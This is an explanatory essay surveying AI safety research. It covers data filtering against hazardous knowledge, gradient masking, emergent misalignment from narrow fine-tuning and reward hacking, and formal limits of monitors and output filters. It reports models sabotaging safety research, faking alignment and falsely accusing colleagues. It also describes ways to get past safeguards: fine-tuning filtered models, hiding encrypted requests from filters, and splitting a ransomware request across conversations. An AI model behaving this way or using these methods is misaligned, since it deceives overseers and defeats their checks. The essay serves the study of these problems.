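Next, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents themselves. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with only post-training safeguards. This is still a modest obstacle, because the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over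 $200,000 to make. An attacker who already has such a collection also needs the model less.

Filtering gives no protection when the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract, as it might if an agent had found the paper with a search tool. Circuit Breaking prevented this because it disrupts how a model processes such text, wherever the text comes from. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

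They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This gave little or no extra protection. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

### Confining knowledge to weights that developers can delete

A filter can remove only the hazardous text it finds. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A less strict setting would keep more useful text but miss more hazardous text.

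Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method that tolerates such misses better. After each piece of text, training computes a gradient, which specifies how far and in which direction to move every weight. Gradient routing masks part of the gradient so that only chosen weights learn from that text. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It divides the attention heads and MLP units in every layer into a large block to keep and a small block to delete, and treats text according to its label:

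| Label | Deletable block while the model predicts the text | Weights that learn from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | on | deletable block |
| Safe | off | kept block |
| None | on | both blocks |

The deletable block is off for safe text so that the kept block learns to work without it. After training, the developers set every weight in the deletable block to zero.

A simplified example shows what happens to a hazardous passage that has no label. Suppose each of two blocks has a number for how well it has learned a certain fact. When the two numbers add up to 1, the model has learned the fact completely. Each passage that states the fact raises every number it is allowed to change by half the gap between the total and 1.

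| | Kept block | Deletable block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one labelled passage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After two | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| After three | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| After one passage that the classifier missed | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 1 |
| After deletion | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

By the time the missed passage arrives, the deletable block already predicts most of it, so the kept block has little left to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. A data filter would remove the three labelled passages, so the model would first learn the fact from the missed passage, which would move its only number from 0 to 0.5. The same classifier mistake would therefore leave eight times as much knowledge in the filtered model as in the kept block. Absorption depends on the deletable block having learned something first, because a missed passage at the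 start of training would also leave 0.5 in the kept block.

Absorption also requires both blocks to process unlabelled text together. Cloud and colleagues tested an older design, DEMix, which sends each text through either a hazardous module or an ordinary one. The ordinary module therefore learns alone from any hazardous text that was not labelled, and deleting the hazardous module removed the unwanted knowledge only when every hazardous text was labelled.

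Their own method beat filtering on a small model of children's stories whenever some of the unwanted stories were unlabelled, though the model became worse at the other stories. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a small group of units. Deleting those units raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 1.69 on hazardous biology and 1.94 on ordinary text. They then trained the model on a little ordinary text to repair it, and retrained it on two hazardous documents. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, so the lasting effect was small but fairly specific. The increase on hazardous biology was almost as large when they left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the method had also affected related knowledge.

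The 2024 method blocks the learning signal as it travels back through the network. This also disturbs learning in other weights, and hazardous text can still change some weights outside the deletable block. Selective gradient masking computes the whole gradient as usual, then sets the kept block's part of it to zero.

### Mislabelled text and relearning

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on English and Spanish stories. In one test they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. The proportion that leaked through also fell as the researchers increased the model's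 size from 8 million to 64 million weights. If this trend continued, masking would suit large models well, but today's leading models are thousands of times larger than those tested.

The method made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was 80% of the way through its training.

A second experiment aimed to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so they contained naturally occurring errors, and many articles on other subjects also included some biology. One filter removed the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. For any given level of general ability, gradient masking left the model worse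 at biology than either filter did. It also retained more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability as an ordinary model.

Shilov and colleagues then measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore each model's knowledge of biology to the level of a model trained on all the data. For comparison, they included RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a trained model to corrupt its internal representation of the unwanted subject.

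| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter on biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The model with gradient masking therefore needed two-thirds of that to recover, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth. RMU evidently left most of the knowledge in the weights, as Circuit Breaking did in *Deep Ignorance*.

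The masked model recovers slowly partly because its general ability is slightly lower. When the researchers compared it with equally weak models trained on filtered data, its recovery eventually matched that of the model with the biology-only filter. Gradient masking seems about as durable as filtering, and its main advantage is that it works better when data is mislabelled. The models were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities, so all these results concern prediction error. Shilov and colleagues expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable when the prompt supplies the hazardous information.

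One training run could produce both a full model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Anthropic already sells one model under two sets of classifiers, but these two models would have different weights, so the company could publish the reduced model without releasing the deleted block.

### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed training material for a similar reason in October 2026, before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which anyone can download from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that hacking texts and vulnerability research tasks had got into two later stages of training. It removed them and kept the general programming material.

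In Moonshot's own test, a model has to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version that kept the material, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement that the new model would otherwise have made over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.5 points).

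Much of the rest probably came from abilities that Moonshot wanted to keep. A model finds a flaw by reading code closely and noticing where the code does something its author did not intend, which is also how programmers fix bugs. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model received far more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that can run code can also try an attack, see why it failed and revise it, so it may work out a method it has never read about. But trial and error with a computer won't reveal which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment, which is the kind of fact WMDP-Bio tests.

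However, Moonshot's comparison does not show how much of the remaining skill came from general ability. Maier says that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, so it kept whatever that model had learned about hacking in pretraining. K3 was already a fairly capable attacker. In tests by British and American government institutes, published by NIST, the US standards agency, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Separating the effect of general ability from that of hacking knowledge would require training a new base model without any text about security, and that model would probably also be worse at writing secure programs.

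Cloud and colleagues describe the same difficulty in biology. Much of what a weapon-maker needs to know is ordinary biology, so a narrow filter may leave enough for a capable model to work with, while a broad one could make the model useless to biologists.

Filtering seems even less suited to behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of models' training data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. A model can insult someone using ordinary words, and some exposure to insults may help it learn what to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes.

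### When leaving data out is an architectural constraint

Filtering usually changes only the training data. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* have the same architecture, and no mechanism intervenes when the filtered ones generate text. The word search enforces an exact rule about which documents enter training, but researchers still have to test the finished model to find out what it learned from the documents that were kept.

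Leaving data out can work as an architectural constraint when the information has no other source. Suppose a bank never trains its chatbot on customers' card numbers or puts them in a prompt. If all the bank's cards start with the same six digits and end with a check digit calculated from the rest, the chatbot has to guess the other nine digits. Its chance of guessing a given customer's number is one in a billion, and neither a clever prompt nor fine-tuning on unrelated text can improve it. Hazardous chemistry is different because a model can often work out a missing fact from others it has learned.

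Gradient masking is an architectural constraint on training. Developers choose in advance which block of weights to keep and which to delete, and text labelled hazardous cannot directly change the kept block. Once they have deleted the other block, no prompt can restore it. The finished model may still state a hazardous fact if the kept block learned it from unlabelled text. Unlearning with RMU or Circuit Breaking, by contrast, is behavioural fine-tuning, and the relearning tests show how much knowledge it can leave in the weights.

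## When narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning is useful because its effects extend beyond the training examples. OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training, for instance, helped with kinds of conflict that were not in the training tasks. But developers choose only the examples, not how far the effects extend or in what direction. In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported that teaching a model one bad programming habit could make it hostile to people in conversations about other subjects, which they called emergent misalignment.

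### Insecure code and the teaching control

Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 programming exercises. In each exercise, a user asked for Python code, and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw that the user had not requested. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what they would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

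*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. When the researchers reworded the selected questions to resemble programming tasks, the rate rose from 20% to 65%.

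Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a security class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. The first control rules out general damage from fine-tuning on code. The second rules out the insecure code by itself, so the cause had to involve giving that code to users who had not asked for it to be insecure.

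The teaching control now looks less convincing. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they added a remark about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1, the teaching purpose had partly hidden the change instead of preventing it. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion weights and found no benefit from the teaching version, which led to misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the original data.

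### Why the change spreads

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) soon showed that the effect did not depend on code. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the loss of trained refusals cannot fully explain the effect.

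Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever ones make the training answers more probable. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's answers come from a mixture of a careful assistant and a malicious one, with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the careful one. The malicious assistant would hide a flaw in 90% of programs, and the careful one would leave a flaw in 10%. Each flawed answer in the training data then multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by nine, so after five flawed answers the odds are about 6 to 1 in its favour. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, both assistants would supply it equally often, so the odds would not change. Adjusting a model's weights to make flawed answers more probable can have a similar result, although real training does not perform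 this calculation.

Wang and colleagues looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature that became more active also responded strongly to speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

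Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before the harmful fine-tuning. An untouched model processed the same text twice, after prompts describing the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. The difference in its internal numbers gave a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The drop to zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also failed to learn to give the bad advice in the training data, so it would have had no narrow behaviour to spread to other subjects.

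Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data inside the model before any harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Writing the same training content as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment.

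These results are compatible with a persona that fine-tuning strengthens mainly in familiar contexts. Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with one persona shared by all misaligned models. They took a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and subtracted the misalignment direction found in a different model, fine-tuned on insecure code. This raised the share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas subtracting the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. Different data may strengthen different characters. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest this, because obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

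None of this explains why learning to write bad code also changes a model's other behaviour. One answer is that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned on one subject, and the result is more stable. This comes from a 2026 paper by Anna Soligo and others, as summarised in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) still considers the cause an open question, because each explanation rests on different data, models and training methods. The paper's own tests of eight models and 13 datasets also show that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways.

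### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Betley's data were artificial, but a model can also learn bad behaviour by accident during reinforcement learning. If a program grades code by running tests on it, a model may learn to write code that exits before any test has run. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a November 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic described such tricks to models in prompts or made-up training documents, then trained the models in the company's own coding environments, where they learned to use the tricks. The models went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be better aligned than they were. Safety training on chat prompts removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

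Other groups have found a less regular pattern. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on their main test of misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of the models learned to cheat, but their wider misconduct varied greatly between models and tests. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking a rule. One small model did so 65% of the time, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley's questions.

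Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a more consistent result with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests that honest solutions would fail. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Reward hacking can therefore lead to other misconduct outside Anthropic's environments too, but how far it spreads depends on details that nobody can yet predict well.

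### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to add an instruction to the training prompts that explains the bad behaviour. By the calculation with two assistants, the behaviour is then no longer evidence of a malicious author. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and left it out after training, which substantially lowered emergent misalignment in three settings. MacDiarmid's group told models during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still cheated, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude. Jose and Stastny confirmed the benefit on Llama, though they note that Golechha and colleagues had measured none.

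Kaczér and colleagues compared this method with several others on a model with 7 billion weights. They wanted to prevent the broad change while letting the model learn whatever the data taught, because a company that sells fine-tuning needs its customers' training to work. These are averages over four harmful datasets (insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice):

| Remedy during training | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Misaligned answers on the trained subject |
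|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Randomly chosen good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The persona vector is a direction associated with evil answers. The researchers add it to the network's activations during training, so that training does not have to shift the weights in that direction, and remove it afterwards. In the last row, they mixed in 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models had assigned them much lower probabilities than the original model did.

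The KL penalty and the persona vector also made it harder for models to learn other tasks. The KL penalty discourages wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. With it, the model scored at most 1% on an arithmetic task in which the symbols had swapped meanings, compared with at least 30% without it. In a separate reinforcement learning test, ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 66% to 91%, but adding the persona vector at the strength used in the table lowered it to 38%. The selected examples caused no such losses, although about 13% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were still incoherent.

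A low rate of misaligned answers on standard questions can be misleading, however. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good chat answers. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Inoculation prompts had a similar weakness in another experiment, where the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without the instruction, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. But telling them never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the training instruction, could bring the claim back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revive the suppressed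 behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the training prompt produced. A developer who does not know which examples were harmful would struggle to guess such prompts.

Some remedies are applied before the harmful training and others after it. Jose and Stastny first trained Llama on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model that had not seen the documents. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a more successful kind of early training, which lowered misalignment outside the trained subject from 0.41 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repair afterwards can be quick. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps after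 the insecure-code training, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, so good behaviour also spread across subjects.

### Training on personality statements

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of spread deliberately. Most training against jailbreaks relies on thousands of harmful requests, and may not cover new kinds of request. Le and colleagues instead used 66 short statements about personality, none of which mentioned bombs, poisons or any other specific harm. The model learned to agree with 45 statements that described traits such as conscientiousness and cooperation (for example, "I choose words with care"), and to disagree with 21 that described flattery, a tendency to make things up, and malice.

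The training also made these answers hard to dislodge. For each statement, software searched for the small change to the network's internal numbers that would most increase the error, and then adjusted the weights so that the model gave the right answer despite the change. This is latent adversarial training, which other researchers had already applied to refusals using more than 150,000 examples. The personality version took between five and ten minutes. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

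| | Original model | Adversarial training on refusals | Personality training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests that succeeded | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| Attacks using computed strings of characters (GCG) | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks by a model that keeps rewriting the request (TAP) | 26% | 6% | 6% |
| School mathematics | 75.4% | 45.8% | 73.7% |

On six other collections of harmful requests, the average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. When Le and colleagues instead trained the model to agree with the bad traits and disagree with the good ones, the success rate of the rewriting attack rose to 38%. The effect therefore depended on the content of the statements, not just the training procedure.

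The benefit was much smaller on Llama 2, where the character-string attack's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%. The Llama 3 model also refused 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful, though it answered 99% of ordinary harmless prompts. Le and colleagues point out that training on refusals led to even more refusals of the harmful-looking prompts (99.6%), but over-refusal may still account for some of the apparent protection. Both Llama models had already been through safety training, so the statements may have strengthened existing refusals. The word "malice" also comes fairly close to naming what the researchers wanted to prevent. Even so, 66 statements that never describe a harmful request changed how the model responded to hundreds of such requests.

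### The narrower reach of a mask

A mask directly affects only the outputs it covers, as does the bank's program for deleting card numbers. If that program also deleted sixteen-digit order numbers by mistake, customers would lose their order numbers, but the chatbot would not start recommending fraud. The program also would not protect a customer's password, although the reason for hiding card numbers applies to passwords too. A chatbot fine-tuned to withhold card numbers might withhold passwords as well, without further examples. It might also stop discussing order numbers, so the bank would have to test for both.

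A mask on one kind of output cannot contain a change that fine-tuning has spread to other kinds. Blocking every insecure program from the GPT-4o model that Betley et al. fine-tuned would have left its medical advice just as dangerous. Masks can still have indirect effects, as they did on the game agents trained with them.

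## Which rules can be enforced exactly and which must be learned from examples

The bank's deletion program can guarantee that its chatbot never sends a customer a sixteen-digit number, but no similar program could guarantee that the chatbot never gives bad advice. Computer scientists proved results about this difference long before chatbots existed, and since 2023 several groups have extended the theory to language models and their training.

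### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors, which are programs that observe another program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. A monitor's decisions can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs. Firewalls and most operating-system controls are monitors in this sense. A grammar mask comes close, though it removes options that would break the rule instead of halting the program.

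Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, rules that forbid some "bad thing" from ever happening. To define this exactly, let a run σ be the whole sequence of a program's steps, and let σ[..*i*] be its first *i* steps. A rule is a safety property if

for every run σ that breaks the rule, there is a step *i* such that σ[..*i*] followed by any continuation also breaks it

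A violation therefore always shows within a finite stretch of behaviour, and no later step can undo it. The monitor needs both conditions because it has to decide at some point, and it can't rely on later steps to repair a bad stretch, since the program might stop first.

A monitor can exactly enforce a ban on sending messages after reading a file. It needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and blocks every attempt to send in the second. It cannot enforce a rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service. However long a customer has waited, the service might still come, so no finite stretch of behaviour breaks the rule. Halting the seller's program wouldn't help, because customers still waiting would then never receive the service.

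Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If the deadline is 1,000 program steps, the monitor can halt the program before step 1,000, which technically satisfies the rule although the customer gets nothing. If the deadline is ten seconds, halting the program doesn't prevent a violation, because time keeps passing.

Later researchers gave monitors more powers. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes monitors that can also suppress or insert steps, which lets them enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Such a monitor could hold a customer's payment until the service arrives and then release it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) covers work on steps that a monitor can observe but not prevent, such as an e-mail reaching an agent's inbox. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement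 Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider corrected problems in the earlier theory and extended it to software that rewrites a program before running it.

### Rules about more than one run

Some rules cannot judge each run separately. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave that name to rules about a system's whole set of runs. Secrecy in its strongest form, non-interference, is one of them. If T is the set of all possible runs, it requires that

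for every run *t* in T, there is a run *t*′ in T with no secret inputs and the same public events

The agent that reveals a salary by its choice of channel breaks this rule, but a monitor checking a single run would detect only a harmless word in a permitted channel. The leak appears when someone compares that run with others. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys formal languages for such rules and methods of checking them. These methods must analyse how several runs relate to one another.

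Removing some of a system's possible runs never breaks a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that chooses freely between printing 0, printing 1 and printing a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a designer removes the first two options, the system always prints the secret. An output filter can also reveal a secret this way. If a filter deletes one customer's PIN wherever it appears, a user who asks the chatbot to list every four-digit number can find the PIN by looking for the gap.

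Designers can avoid the problem by enforcing a stricter safety property that implies secrecy. One example is a ban on sending public messages after reading secrets, which was rejected as too restrictive for FIDES.

Limits on averages are hyperproperties too. A system can meet a one-second limit on mean response time over all runs even if some responses take a minute. A rule that fewer than one answer in a thousand may be harmful is also a hyperproperty, since no single answer can break it.

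### Why rules about meaning are harder

A ban on instructions for making a poison has the form of a safety property, because a violation appears in a finite piece of text and no later sentence can undo it. But a monitor also needs a computable test for violations, and this test would have to depend on what the text means.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish rules about patterns, such as a list of banned words, from rules about meaning. They begin with models that read and write code. Suppose a filter must reject every program that prints a certain card number. If someone silences the output of any other program and adds a final line that prints the number, the combined program prints it only if the original one finishes. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do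 this. Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They see it as a sign of practical difficulty and point to the long struggle to detect malware. The theorem also does not rule out a cautious filter that rejects every program it cannot analyse, though it would reject many harmless ones.

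Their second argument covers outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. For any permitted text *m* and any forbidden text *y*, some code turns *y* into *m*. If the user might know that code, the filter must forbid *m* as well. A consistent filter must therefore allow everything or forbid everything.

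The proof relies on knowledge a user might have, however unlikely. A code that turns "Good morning" into a poison recipe would already have to contain the recipe, so a user who had the code would learn nothing from the model. Ordinary encryption with a short key avoids this objection, but it produces gibberish, which a filter can block.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how to hide encrypted messages in text that reads normally. When a language model assigns two words equal probability, the software in effect flips a coin to choose between them. An attacker can replace these coin flips with the bits of an encrypted message. Because the bits look random, the text looks like the model's ordinary output, but someone who knows the model can recover the bits from the words.

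The attacker uses this method to hide a harmful request in a prompt, and locks the request with a time-lock puzzle. The key is

*r* raised to the power 2*ᵗ*, divided by *n*, keeping only the remainder

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 3 × 11 = 33, someone who doesn't know the primes has to square 2 ten times, keeping the remainder each time, and ends at 16. The attacker knows the primes, so they can first reduce the exponent, 1,024, to its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With a huge *n* and *t*, the attacker still makes the puzzle quickly, while everyone else needs a long calculation that more computers would not speed up. If the model has time for the calculation and the filter doesn't, the model can read the request and the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

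The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the filter lacks full access to the model's weights and architecture. It also uses a model built to look for hidden requests and obey them. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, but note that attackers have sometimes exploited weaknesses that at first seemed theoretical. They prove a similar result for output filters, which holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. There, whether the text is harmful depends on the hidden message, and the filter cannot determine whether it is harmful in any reasonable time.

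These theorems show that no method of building fast outside filters can work for every possible model, but they don't show that filters fail on the models companies sell. They also don't cover filters that read the model's internal numbers, such as the probe built by Cunningham and colleagues. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires judgement inside the model, but their proofs support the weaker claim that an outside filter cannot always make an untrustworthy model safe. The proofs also don't show that training can produce reliable judgement.

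Filters of every kind, including those that check only patterns, can also miss a harmful request that is split into harmless parts. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who asks for the parts of a ransomware program in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. Each part, such as a function that encrypts a file, has innocent uses, so a filter that judges one response at a time has no basis for blocking any of them.

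### What training leaves within an attacker's reach

Training does not need a computable definition of harm, but it has limits of its own. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a trained model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and an ill-behaved one, much like the careful and malicious assistants in the account of emergent misalignment. The ill-behaved writer starts with a small share α of the probability. An attacker fills the prompt with sentences typical of that writer, and each one is evidence that the ill-behaved writer is at work. If each sentence multiplies the odds by e^β, then after *n* sentences

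odds of the ill-behaved writer = α/(1 − α) × e^(β*n*)

Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt exists that brings the model's behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved writer's, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a length in sentences of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

In their rough estimates from Llama models, log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With values of 18 and 5, the ill-behaved writer starts with a share of about one in 66 million, yet five sentences are enough to bring the behaviour within 0.01. If further training makes this writer a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only about 1.4 more sentences. Generating a thousand responses and choosing the best-behaved one adds the same amount, whereas no prompt of any length can get past a working mask.

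Softmax gives every output a nonzero probability, but the theorem requires more than that. It treats the model as a mixture of two writers, and assumes that the ill-behaved one stays ill-behaved after any prompt and keeps producing sentences measurably different from the other's. It also assumes that the attacker can write a long enough prompt and that nothing screens it. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved writer from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model turned disagreeable after about three sentences, as the formula predicted. This supports the theory for a mild personality trait, but does not test whether a few sentences can make a model give dangerous instructions.

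Wolf and colleagues also conjecture from their experiments that safety training may make the ill-behaved writer rarer but easier to bring out. Their estimate of β was about five times as high for the chat model as for the model before safety training.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward that any method can reach at a given KL distance from the original model. Picking the best of several responses comes close to this limit. But both the reward and the distance are averages, so the result does not show how a model behaves on the prompts an attacker would choose.

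### Keeping a rule on average

Suppose a developer requires that at most 1% of responses be harmful, and that attackers send 1% of all prompts. Two very different models would pass:

| | Harmful responses to ordinary prompts | Harmful responses to attackers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Second model | 0% | 100% | 1% |

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, offer a training method with a guarantee of this average kind. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a separate cost model scores harm from 0 to 1. If *R* is the average reward, *C* the average harm score and *d* the limit on harm, training maximises

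*R* − λ × max(*C* − *d*, 0)

The second term is zero while the average harm score stays within the limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between −*R*max and *R*max, and λ is at least *R*max/ε, the best solution keeps the average harm score at or below *d* + ε. This is because the penalty for exceeding the limit by more than ε would be larger than any possible reward. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that the best permitted model has a reward of at least zero, but this is easy to correct by doubling the minimum λ.

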